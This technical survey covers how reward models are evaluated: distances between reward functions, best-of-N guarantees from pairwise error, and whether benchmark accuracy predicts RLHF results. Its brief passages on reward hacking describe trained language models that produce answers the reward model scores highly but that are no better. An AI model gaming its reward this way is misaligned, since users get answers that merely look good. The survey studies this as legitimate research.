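They tested both distances in two simulations, one in which an agent moves to a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, and one in which a robot arm reaches for a target. The table gives the distance of several reward functions from the true one, using transitions from an agent that acted at random, and the true reward that a policy earned after training on each function. All figures are averages over five runs:

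| Reward function | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: reward earned | Arm: EPIC | Arm: DARD | Arm: reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped reward, with noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| The same, with impossible transitions in the training data | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
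| Learned from comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The function in the second row tests the explanation. It is equivalent to the true reward on every possible transition and random on the rest. EPIC gives it a large distance, although policies trained on it do well. The two functions learned from reward values provide better evidence. Including impossible transitions in the training data reduced the EPIC distance in the first simulation from 0.690 to 0.014 but hardly changed the reward earned. The large distance must therefore have come almost entirely from transitions that no agent could make.

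For the robot arm, EPIC also wrongly places the function learned from comparisons closer to the true reward than the one learned from reward values, though policies trained on the former earned less than half as much reward. DARD ranks the two correctly, but their distances differ by only 0.014, which is a poor indication of such a large difference in reward. In the first simulation, Wulfe and colleagues deliberately gave the learned functions inputs that would make them unreliable on impossible transitions, which weakens the evidence from that simulation. The robot-arm functions had no such inputs.

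DARD needs a good model of the environment and assumes that the environment will not change much. It also works poorly where all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as with a robot that moves in very small steps. Noise in the learned reward function can then be larger than the real differences in reward.

### What later work found

Skalse and colleagues showed that impossible transitions can still affect DARD. Their example has three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two reward functions give zero for every transition in the cycle and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy earns zero under both, so both rank all policies equally, but the DARD distance between the two reward functions is positive.

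Skalse and colleagues propose distances called STARC metrics, which avoid this. One version replaces the reward for each action with its average over the states that can follow, then removes shaping by using the value of each state under a fixed policy. They measured how well each distance correlated with regret, the reward lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward function. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this version of STARC.

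DARD's advantage over EPIC almost disappears in this test. However, the reward functions were random rather than learned, so the test does not show how often learned functions go wrong on impossible transitions. Those transitions may still matter, because a version that removed shaping without averaging over the following states could match the full version only with a distance measure that weights each transition by its probability. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this may be because such a measure gives impossible transitions no weight and reduces the effect of very unlikely ones.

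Nyanhongo and colleagues examined a different problem, which arises when the data leave out many transitions. A learned reward function can assign a reward to any transition, but a table of recorded rewards covers only those in the data. When EPIC's averages are estimated from such a table, the sum includes only the recorded transitions, but the divisor counts all transitions, including the missing ones. In an example with eight states, they added random shaping to the same reward 1,000 times and calculated the adjusted reward for one transition, which should have been the same each time. Its standard deviation was 0 with a complete table, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing.

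They then compared pairs of equivalent reward functions, which differed only in shaping, on a 20 × 20 grid. The correct distance between them is zero. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did almost as badly as a plain correlation with no correction for shaping, however many times the agent crossed the grid. DARD was also sensitive to missing transitions. The distance that Nyanhongo and colleagues designed for sparse data came closer to zero than EPIC or DARD, but the test covered only shaping, which that distance is designed to remove.

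Removing impossible transitions does not solve the problem of dishes 4 and 7. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero only if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. In the example with states A, B and C, the user and the agent rank the policies that lead to B and C differently, so the distance between them is positive even while A is reachable and both would go there. A positive distance is reasonable if training might stop before the agent finds the best policy, because the agent may then end up with one of the others. But if the agent reliably finds the best policy and the environment will not change, the distance counts disagreements that never affect what the agent does.

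## What does pairwise accuracy guarantee when the best of many answers is picked?

Many AI systems improve their output by drawing several answers to the same prompt and returning the one that a reward model scores highest. This method, called best-of-N, is a choice from a menu of N answers, with the reward model supplying the ordering. We know how the menus arise, because the language model draws the answers independently. When N is 2, pairwise accuracy is exactly how often the reward model picks the better answer. With larger N, reward models that are equally accurate on pairs can give very different results.

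### Pairs drawn from the language model's own answers

Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every score for one prompt doesn't change which answer is picked. The relevant Kendall distance is therefore between orderings of the answers to a single prompt, and this distance can be averaged over prompts.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define the pairwise error, a distance between the reward model's ordering of answers and the true reward's ordering, which the reward model is supposed to reproduce. It is an average over pairs of answers drawn from the language model. A pair counts as 1 if the two orderings rank it in opposite ways, and as one half if only one of them has a tie. The pairwise error is therefore a normalised Kendall distance, with each pair weighted by how often the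 language model produces it. Without ties, it equals one minus the pairwise accuracy on pairs drawn in the same way. Accuracy on a benchmark whose answers come from other models may be quite different.

Ties matter more here than they did for the canteen, because judges often give several answers the same score. In an example from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge ties all four, the pick is random and its average quality is 0.74. That judge's pairwise error over the six pairs is 50 per cent. A judge that puts the best answer first and reverses the other three also has an error of 50 per cent, but it always picks the answer worth 0.90.

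### Three reward models with the same accuracy

Suppose the language model's possible answers have a strict true order, and no single answer is common enough to turn up twice. Compare three reward models that each get one part of this order wrong:

- TopFlip reverses the order of the best tenth of answers.
- BottomFlip reverses the order of the worst tenth.
- WorstFirst moves the worst 0.5 per cent of answers to the top and keeps the order otherwise.

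TopFlip gets a pair wrong only if both answers come from the best tenth, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. The calculation for BottomFlip is the same. WorstFirst gets a pair wrong if exactly one answer comes from the worst 0.5 per cent, which has probability 2 × 0.005 × 0.995, again about 1 per cent. All three would score 99 per cent on a test of pairwise accuracy. The table shows how often their picks differ from the true best of the N answers:

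| Reward model | N = 2 | N = 16 | N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopFlip | 1% | 48.5% | almost 100% |
| BottomFlip | 1% | 10^−16 | 10^−200 |
| WorstFirst | 1% | 7.7% | 63% |

TopFlip picks a different answer whenever the menu has at least two answers from the best tenth. With 16 answers, this has probability 1 − 0.9^16 − 16 × 0.1 × 0.9^15, or 48.5 per cent. BottomFlip picks a different answer only if all 16 come from the worst tenth. WorstFirst returns one of the worst answers whenever the menu contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.995^N.

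With 16 answers, the joint-availability bound is about 120 per cent for all three, so it can't distinguish them.

### How often the picks differ and how much that costs

When N is 16, TopFlip misses the true best answer about six times as often as WorstFirst. But TopFlip still returns an answer from the best tenth whenever there is one, while WorstFirst, when it is wrong, returns one of the worst answers the language model can produce.

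One way to measure the cost is the win rate, the probability that the pick is truly better than another answer drawn at random from the language model. Random picking has a win rate of 50 per cent. A perfect reward model reaches N/(N + 1), because its pick loses only if the extra answer is the best of all N + 1. For some tasks, though, only an exceptional answer is any use. Suppose the prompt asks for a mathematical proof and only the best 1 per cent of answers are correct. Then the probability that the pick is one of these matters more:

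| Reward model | Win rate, N = 16 | Win rate, N = 200 | Correct proof, N = 16 | Correct proof, N = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 94.1% | 99.5% | 14.9% | 86.6% |
| TopFlip | 92.1% | 90.5% | 3.6% | almost 0% |
| BottomFlip | 94.1% | 99.5% | 14.9% | 86.6% |
| WorstFirst | 86.9% | 36.7% | 13.8% | 31.8% |

TopFlip has a higher win rate than WorstFirst, and with 200 answers the gap is large. But TopFlip is much worse for finding proofs, because it returns a correct proof only if every answer drawn from the best tenth is correct. As in the canteen example, how often the picks differ doesn't determine which ordering is worse to follow.

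Picking from more answers can also make the result worse. TopFlip's win rate peaks at 92.6 per cent with 25 answers. WorstFirst's peaks at 87.1 per cent with 14, and with 138 or more it is lower than that of an answer picked at random.

### From pairwise error to win rate

Sriraman and Block's main result limits how much win rate best-of-N can lose for a given pairwise error. The most important step is to show that best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is in a single draw from the language model. Best-of-N can return an answer only if the model has drawn it, and the chance of drawing a particular answer in N attempts is at most N times the chance of drawing it in one.

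Best-of-N makes only the highest-scoring answers close to N times as likely. If an answer outscores a share u of the language model's answers, best-of-N multiplies its probability by N·u^(N − 1). With 16 answers, the top-scoring answer becomes 16 times as likely and the median answer about 2,000 times less likely. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the fact that this factor depends only on the ranks of the scores, which they can estimate by sampling.

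The reward model ranks two answers drawn from the language model incorrectly with probability ε, the pairwise error. Any given answer is at most N times as likely to be the pick as it is to be a single draw, so the reward model ranks the pick and a fresh answer incorrectly with probability at most N·ε.

For strict orderings, this guarantees a limit on how far the win rate can fall. The reward model ranks its own pick above the fresh answer with probability N/(N + 1), which is also the win rate of a perfect reward model. The true win rate can be at most N·ε lower. With ε at 1 per cent and N at 16, the loss is at most 16 percentage points. The actual losses are about 2 points for TopFlip, practically 0 for BottomFlip and 7 for WorstFirst, so the limit is only about twice the actual loss for WorstFirst. With 200 answers and the same ε, the limit is 200 points, which is more than any win rate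 could fall.

Sriraman and Block's Theorem 3 is more general. It compares best-of-N with any other way of producing answers, called the comparator, and limits the regret, which is the comparator's win rate minus that of best-of-N. Up to a constant factor, the regret is at most

N·ε·log(1/ε) + excess(M), with M = N/log(1/ε).

The first term comes from errors in the reward model and grows with N. The second comes from drawing too few answers. excess(M) is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds M times the language model's. For example, a comparator that always answers from the best 1 per cent makes those answers 100 times as likely as the language model does. Its excess(M) is 1 − M/100 for M up to 100, and zero beyond that.

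The proof has three parts:

1. Replace the comparator with the closest one that makes no answer more than M times as likely as the language model does. This costs at most excess(M). Judging the replacement by the reward model instead of the true reward changes its win rate by at most M·ε.
2. Imitate the replacement by drawing N answers and accepting or rejecting each at random, which fails with probability at most about e^(−N/M). Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of the same N answers, so by the reward model's own scores it does at least as well as the imitation.
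3. Judge the best-of-N pick by the true reward again. This costs at most N·ε, by the step described above.

These add up to excess(M) + (M + N)·ε + ½e^(−N/M), with no hidden constant. The theorem's value of M makes the last term half of ε. This M is less than N when ε is small, so the factor of log(1/ε) in the first term is unnecessary.

For the comparator that always answers from the best 1 per cent, setting M to 100 makes the excess zero. With 500 answers and a pairwise error of 0.01 per cent, the sum then limits the regret to at most 6.3 percentage points. With a pairwise error of 1 per cent, the limit is more than 600 points, so a pairwise accuracy of 99 per cent is far too low for a useful guarantee of this kind.

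The guarantee also depends on the opponent. Developers often measure win rate against a strong rival model rather than their own. If the rival makes some answers up to L times as likely as the language model does, Sriraman and Block's error term grows by a factor of L. A rival may well write answers that the language model would almost never produce, which would make L so large that the guarantee is useless.

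### What no other method could avoid

Sriraman and Block show that, in the worst case, no other rule for using the scores can do much better than best-of-N. For any method that uses only answers drawn from the language model and their scores, they construct a case in which the regret is at least one-sixth of the smallest value of M·ε + excess(M).

In this case the reward model gives every answer the same score, while the true reward is 1 for a small set of good answers and 0 for the rest. These scores don't distinguish the good answers from the rest, so there must be some set the method rarely picks from. If the language model draws from that set 1 per cent of the time, the pairwise error is just under 1 per cent, because only pairs with exactly one good answer count, and each counts as half an error. A comparator that makes the good answers 16 times as likely returns one 16 per cent of the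 time. The method returns one at most 2 per cent of the time, so it loses at least 7 percentage points of win rate.

With the right N, best-of-N therefore matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. But the right N depends on the pairwise error and the comparator, and a developer knows neither exactly. A reward model that scores everything the same is also an extreme case, so another method could still do better with the reward models people actually use.

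Even a perfect reward model needs enough answers to choose from. Suppose the comparator always finds one of the best 1 per cent of answers, and all the others are equally bad. Sriraman and Block show that the regret is then at least ½ × 0.99^N, so reducing it to 5 percentage points takes at least 230 answers.

### Errors among the highest scores

As N grows, the pick comes from a smaller and smaller group of high-scoring answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 answers, about half of all picks come from the top 1 per cent by score. They also prove that if rewards run from 0 to 1 and two reward models differ only in which answers make up the top share δ, the average true reward of their picks differs by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. When δ is 0.5 per cent, this limit is 0.077 with 16 answers and 0.63 with 200. So the fault in WorstFirst has little effect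 until N is a sizeable fraction of 1/δ, which is 200.

A test on random pairs would hardly reveal this fault. Among 1,000 pairs, about ten would include one of the misplaced answers, so the measured accuracy would be about 99 per cent. But if someone scored 1,000 answers, most or all of the top five would probably be terrible.

When N is very large, the quality of the pick depends on how common extreme errors are. Gui and colleagues treat each score as the true reward, which has a limited range, plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, drawing more answers always helps, and the pick approaches the best possible quality. If they follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common, the improvement levels off. If extreme errors are even more common, as in Student's t distribution, the pick's average quality eventually falls back to that of a random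 answer, because an extremely high score is much more likely to come from a huge error than from a good answer.

In their simulations with up to 512 answers, t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline no matter how strongly the scores correlated with the true reward. With 30 degrees of freedom, there was no decline, although the theory implies one would eventually occur. A test can therefore show that best-of-N is safe only up to the number of answers tested.

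The assumption that errors are independent of quality also matters. If errors are largest for the worst answers, best-of-N can do worse than picking at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. In one simulation where best-of-N declined for this reason, the scores still ranked 82.8 per cent of pairs correctly.

### Keeping the error from growing with N

Sriraman and Block propose a simple change that stops the guarantee from getting worse as N grows. Draw N answers, keep the N/M with the highest scores (rounded up), and return one of these at random. Up to a constant factor, the regret is then at most

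excess(M) + M·ε + 1/N.

The pairwise error is now multiplied by M, which stays fixed however many answers there are. As N grows, the method approaches drawing from the top 1/M of all answers by score. This gives the highest average score possible without making any answer more than M times as likely as before.

With 200 answers and M at 16, the method picks at random from the 13 answers with the highest scores. Under WorstFirst, one of these is terrible on average, so the method returns a terrible answer about 8 per cent of the time instead of 63. WorstFirst's win rate rises from 37 to about 89 per cent, and TopFlip's rises from 90.5 to about 93 per cent. With a perfect reward model, though, the method lowers the win rate from 99.5 to 96.5 per cent. This is a small loss to accept if the highest scores may be wrong, but the developer still has to choose M without knowing the pairwise error.

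### Expected reward instead of win rate

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had reached a less favourable view of best-of-N. They measure a reward model by its squared error, the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over the language model's answers. They measure the quality of the selected answers by expected reward, which accounts for how much better one answer is than another.

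Their upper bound also has one term that falls with N and one that rises. The falling term is proportional to C/N, up to a logarithmic factor. C, the coverage coefficient, is the comparator's probability of giving an answer divided by the sampled model's probability of giving it, averaged over the comparator's answers. The rising term is √(N·e²), where e² is the average squared error of the scores on ordinary answers. It has this form because the average squared error on the picked answers is at most N·e², and the average size of an error is at most the square root of the average squared error. If scores between 0 and 1 are typically wrong by 0.01, the rising term is 0.04 with 16 answers and 0.14 with 200.

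With the best choice of N, the loss is proportional to e^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general, although the best possible method has a loss proportional to e. If e is 0.001, then e^(2/3) is 0.01, so the loss from best-of-N is ten times as large, ignoring constants. Best-of-N matches the best method's rate only when no answer is very much more likely under the comparator than under the language model.

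InferenceTimePessimism, a method proposed in the same paper, achieves the better rate. It never returns an answer that scores below a set threshold, and it weights every other answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds that threshold. An answer with a wrongly inflated score becomes somewhat more likely to be returned, but it can't be returned every time. Once there are enough answers, adding more doesn't weaken this guarantee either.

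Sriraman and Block argue that the poor result for best-of-N comes from measuring performance by expected reward. Huang and colleagues' difficult cases contain a few rare answers with very high rewards, which hardly affect the win rate. Sriraman and Block show that when win rate is the goal, InferenceTimePessimism can do many times worse than drawing at random from the top-scoring answers. If every answer is either right or wrong, expected reward and win rate are equivalent, so the disagreement disappears.

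Sriraman and Block prefer win rate partly because reward models usually learn from comparisons, which never reveal a numerical true reward. This is a good reason to doubt the numbers in a reward model, but it doesn't show that the size of a loss is unimportant. A user who needs a correct proof loses a great deal by getting a nearly correct one, whether or not the training data recorded how much.

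### Why small pairwise error does not limit lost reward

A small pairwise error does not guarantee a small squared error, or vice versa. Doubling every score leaves all the picks unchanged, so the pairwise error stays at zero, but the squared error can become as large as we like. If half of the answers are almost equally good, tiny errors in the scores can scramble their order, although a wrong pick is then almost as good as the right one. Sriraman and Block give an example in which the pairwise error is at least 6.25 per cent however small the squared error becomes.

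They also prove that a small pairwise error does not limit how much reward can be lost. In their construction, the reward model gives the same top score to a group of answers, a small part of which is worthless, so the method sometimes returns a worthless answer. Making the good answers a thousand times more valuable makes the loss a thousand times larger, but the pairwise error stays the same because no pair changes order.

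This proof requires rewards without an upper limit, but limiting them to between 0 and 1 would not help much. Suppose the best 0.5 per cent of answers have rewards of almost 1 and the rest almost 0, with tiny differences so that no two are tied. A reward model that reverses the order of the best 1 per cent has a pairwise error of only 0.01 per cent. With 200 answers to choose from, a perfect reward model picks a high-reward answer 63 per cent of the time, but this one does so only 23 per cent of the time. The expected reward falls by about 0.4, although N·ε is only 0.02 and the win rate falls by less than one percentage point.

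When the best option is usually well ahead of the others, small errors in the scores are less likely to change the pick. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the reward lost by a system that always takes the highest-scoring action. Without any assumption about the gap between the best action and the others, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the squared error. As people's preference for the best action becomes clearer, the bound approaches the squared error itself. For a squared error of 0.001, the bound falls from 0.1 towards 0.001, ignoring constants. But this benefit depends on a clear gap between the best option and the next, and a language model that draws hundreds of answers will often produce several that are nearly equally good.

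### The error on a single pair

The loss from picking the wrong option depends only on that option and the best one. Ariq and Ahmad (2026) prove this in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* for choosing among policies with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how well each policy would do. The policy with the highest prediction is predicted to do at least as well as the truly best policy, so the true gap between the two can't be larger than the error in the predicted gap.

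Errors that affect both policies equally cancel out. If the simulator underestimates every policy by 50 points, it still ranks the best one first. The same argument applies to best-of-N when the reward model's scores are on the same scale as the true reward. The loss from choosing the top-scored answer is then at most the model's error in estimating the reward difference between that answer and the best one.

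Nobody knows in advance which pair this will be, and it is not typical. The picked option has the highest prediction, so its prediction is more likely than most to be too high, and a larger pool gives more chances for an unusually large error. The average error over random pairs can therefore be much smaller than the error on this pair.

Ariq and Ahmad tested this with 45 policies for each of two simulated robots. For the first robot, Kendall's tau between predicted and true performance was 0.96, and the loss from picking the policy with the highest predicted performance fell as the pool grew from 8 to 32 policies. For the second, tau was 0.80, meaning about 10 per cent of pairs were predicted in the wrong order, and the loss rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale as the pool grew. The pools overlapped and came from the same 45 policies, so the increase may not hold for other sets.

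Some tests focus on pairs that include the best answer. Each item in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, has one preferred answer and three rejected ones. Its best-of-N accuracy counts an item as correct only if the preferred answer scores higher than all three others. A reward model that gets 90 per cent of these comparisons right can get as few as 70 per cent of the items right, if its mistakes fall on different items, or as many as 90 per cent, if they fall on the same ones. With 15 rejected answers per item, the range would be from 0 to 90 per cent.

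## Do reward-model accuracy scores predict the behaviour of trained models?

Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged and uses only the order of the scores. Developers also use reward models to change the language model, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because a full training run is expensive, developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers with known labels. This accuracy predicts training results in some settings but not in others, partly because training depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

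### How accuracy benchmarks are built

The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), contains pairs of answers in which one has a subtle but verifiable fault, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of which are previously unreleased questions that people had put to AI systems. In five of its six categories, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model earns credit only if it scores the right one highest, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

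The answers come from 20 language models or from people. Some wrong answers are natural mistakes. Malik and colleagues produced others deliberately by telling language models to make subtle factual errors or by giving them a slightly altered question. Reward models detected the natural factual errors less often than the deliberate ones.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, use two collections of answers. One has 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 leading language models, each pair with a human vote. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all from the same language model, which automatic checks mark as right or wrong. The second is closer to training, where a reward model scores only answers from the language model being trained, and those answers change as training proceeds.

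A benchmark can rank reward models in the wrong order if its answers don't come from the language model being trained. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained one reward model on answers from an existing dataset and another on answers from the language model they were about to train. On pairs of answers from the dataset, the first was right 76 per cent of the time and the second 63 per cent. On pairs from the language model, the first was right 59 per cent of the time and the second 66 per cent. Importance weighting can't correct for such a difference if the benchmark has no answers like the language model's own.

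### Why the right order may not be enough

Even perfect accuracy, measured on the right set of answers, doesn't guarantee that training will work well. Razin and colleagues trace this to reward variance, the variance of the scores across the answers that the language model gives to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers. When it is low, all the likely answers have almost the same score, so the training updates are small.

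Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, a, b and c, from best to worst. The language model gives a and b about half the time each and c almost never. Compare two reward models whose scores must lie between −1 and 1:

| Reward model | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 3 of 3 |
| Steep | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |

In a simple model of training, each answer has its own adjustable parameter and the parameters follow the gradient of the average score. The probability p of answer a grows at the rate 2g·p²(1 − p)², where g is the gap between the scores of a and b. The gap is 0.01 for Flat and 2 for Steep, so training with Flat takes about 200 times as long to reach the same p. Almost all of the range in Flat's scores lies between c and the other answers, and the language model hardly ever gives c.

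Razin and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the time needed to raise the average true reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Dividing V by a thousand therefore multiplies the bound by ten. The bound holds because a low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly.

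They then compare two reward models for the same prompt, which has |Y| possible answers. Let y* be an answer whose true reward exceeds the current average by more than the desired improvement, and let π(y*) be its initial probability. For any initial language model, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the improvement take arbitrarily long. Another reward model, whose accuracy over uniformly drawn pairs is at most 2/|Y|, achieves it in a time at most proportional to 1/π(y*).

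The appendix derives the figure 2/|Y| by counting the pairs that the inaccurate reward model ranks correctly. The model gives its highest score to y* and correctly ranks only the pairs that consist of y* and a truly worse answer. There are at most |Y| − 1 such pairs out of |Y|(|Y| − 1)/2, so the model's accuracy is at most 2/|Y|. With a thousand possible answers, that is 0.2 per cent.

If y* is the best answer, this reward model reverses the order of all the other answers but still picks y* whenever every answer is available. Pairwise accuracy doesn't reflect this agreement about the best answer, but choice disagreement or a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking would.

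Neither a weighted count of discordant pairs nor a comparison of choices from menus would detect the fault in the perfectly accurate reward model. Its ordering is the true one, so the count is zero and it makes the right choice from every menu. The fault lies entirely in the size of the gaps between scores, which no weighting of ordinal pairs can correct. The full version of the theorem supports this, since it allows any distribution over pairs and almost any two levels of accuracy. The fault is harmless for best-of-N, where Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

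The "fast" reward model may not be fast in practice, because the proof assumes exact gradients and a language model with a separate parameter for every possible answer. A particular long answer may also have a tiny probability, which makes 1/π(y*) enormous. The theorem shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine the speed of training, but it gives no reason to expect that inaccurate reward models generally do well.

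Multiplying all the scores by a constant can widen small gaps, but it also magnifies the noise in gradients that developers estimate from samples. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, it did not change the pattern of results.

Small gaps between scores can also limit how much training changes the model. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, equal to a coefficient λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the initial language model. Under the best policy with this penalty, each answer's probability is its initial probability times e^(r/λ), where r is its score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If λ is 0.05, Flat's gap of 0.01 raises the probability of answer a only from 50 to 55 per cent, however long training lasts.

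The same reward model can also suit one language model and not another. Razin and colleagues construct two reward models that each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. Training with either one is fast for language models that already give its high-scoring answer fairly often, and slow for those that almost never do. A single ranking of reward models therefore can't be right for every language model.

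### Experiments on reward variance

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. An existing reward model stood in for the true reward. They trained five new ones on different mixtures of answers from the language model and from a dataset, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps in the true reward without changing its order. All scores were on a common scale:

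| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of training prompts with the language model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
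| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with a reward model that ranked answers in the true order, but with smaller gaps between their scores, raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the inaccurate reward models worked better than the true reward. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate reward models and sometimes fell. By then the language model was reward hacking, which means it was producing answers that the reward model scored highly but that were no better.

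After one pass, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

These figures understate how well accuracy predicts training results, because one of the six reward models was built to be accurate but to train the language model slowly. Variance and accuracy on the language model's answers rank the other five identically, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The published rank correlations imply that, among these five, each measure has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the gain in true reward. The experiment confirms that small gaps can slow training, but not that this is the main difference between commonly used reward models.

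A second experiment used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train language models with up to 3 billion. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between language models, and it was not always the most accurate. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest score variance for every language model. It produced the largest rise in its own scores but not the largest rise in true reward, because large gaps between scores speed up training but don't help if the scores rank responses in the wrong order.

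### Where accuracy predicts well

Accuracy predicts results well when only the order of the reward scores matters and the reward models vary widely in quality. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by letting each pick from 16 answers by the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT. The reward models' scores on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions.

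The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got more of the 16 answers right, so the choice of reward model made less difference. The high correlation therefore applies to menus that contain both good and bad answers.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a similar but weaker relationship. They trained ten reward models on the same data, reversing a different share of the labels for each, then treated each model in turn as the true reward and tested the other nine against it. For each of the 90 combinations, they divided the gain in true reward from using the tested model by the gain from using the true reward model. With best-of-N, the rank correlation between this ratio and accuracy was 0.75. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so they are far from independent.

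Frick and colleagues found that accuracy also predicted which trained models users preferred. They used nine reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and users cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the resulting language models and three others. Accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of these votes. The benchmark's overall correlation with the results was 0.77, rising to 0.80 when they scored each reward model by its accuracy in its weaker categories instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a language model can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

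Their training method helps explain this success. Each reward model scored 16 answers to a prompt, and the training pair consisted of the top answer and another at a randomly chosen rank. The language model learned to favour the top answer by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use the scores. Only the order of the scores affected the data, so the problem of small gaps between scores couldn't arise.

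With nine reward models, however, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared 12 measures across 12 domains, and the highest correlation among so many is likely to be an overestimate. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes, but all nine models were popular and performed well on that benchmark, so there was less variation for it to predict.

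Accuracy can also predict how much a trained model's results depend on length and formatting. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that this dependence was weaker in language models trained with reward models that were more accurate on its hard comparisons, which test whether a reward model scores substance above style.

### Where accuracy predicts poorly

The link is weaker for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that uses the reward scores themselves. With the same ten reward models, Wen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.61 for PPO and 0.75 for best-of-N. Reward models of similar accuracy could also give quite different results.

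Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. The last two columns report results on different sets of tests, so their levels aren't comparable:

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Result of best-of-16 | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with the same lineage as the language model and suitable training prompts | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
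| Three based on a different model, Llama 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The language model scored 54.1 before training. The three reward models based on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and the best results for best-of-16, but PPO with them barely improved the language model. Among the nine suitable reward models, a gap of almost 20 points on the benchmark had practically no effect on the result. Other accuracy benchmarks showed the same pattern.

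The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the result after PPO depends heavily on which reward models are included. It is 0.72 across all 17, but −0.72 without the three poor ones. The benchmark is useful for ruling out bad reward models, but it would have been a bad way to choose among the rest.

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to a mismatch between the reward model and the language model or its training prompts. Low reward variance could be part of the reason, since it depends on both the reward model and the language model, but Malik and colleagues do not report the variance.

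In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models give better results than highly accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to answer questions, using reward models saved at different stages of their own training. The results are weak evidence that high accuracy does harm, because the answers were scored for relevance, factuality and completeness by other reward models, with accuracies of only 70, 78 and 71 per cent. The best of the tested reward models reached 69, 77 and 70 per cent, so the scoring models were hardly more reliable than the ones being tested. Chen and colleagues also give no correlation coefficients.

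Reward hacking is another explanation for why accuracy scores can predict behaviour poorly. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reviews criticism that reward models rely on features that merely tend to accompany good answers. Such a reward model can score well on a benchmark, but training with it may produce answers that have those features and little else that makes an answer good.

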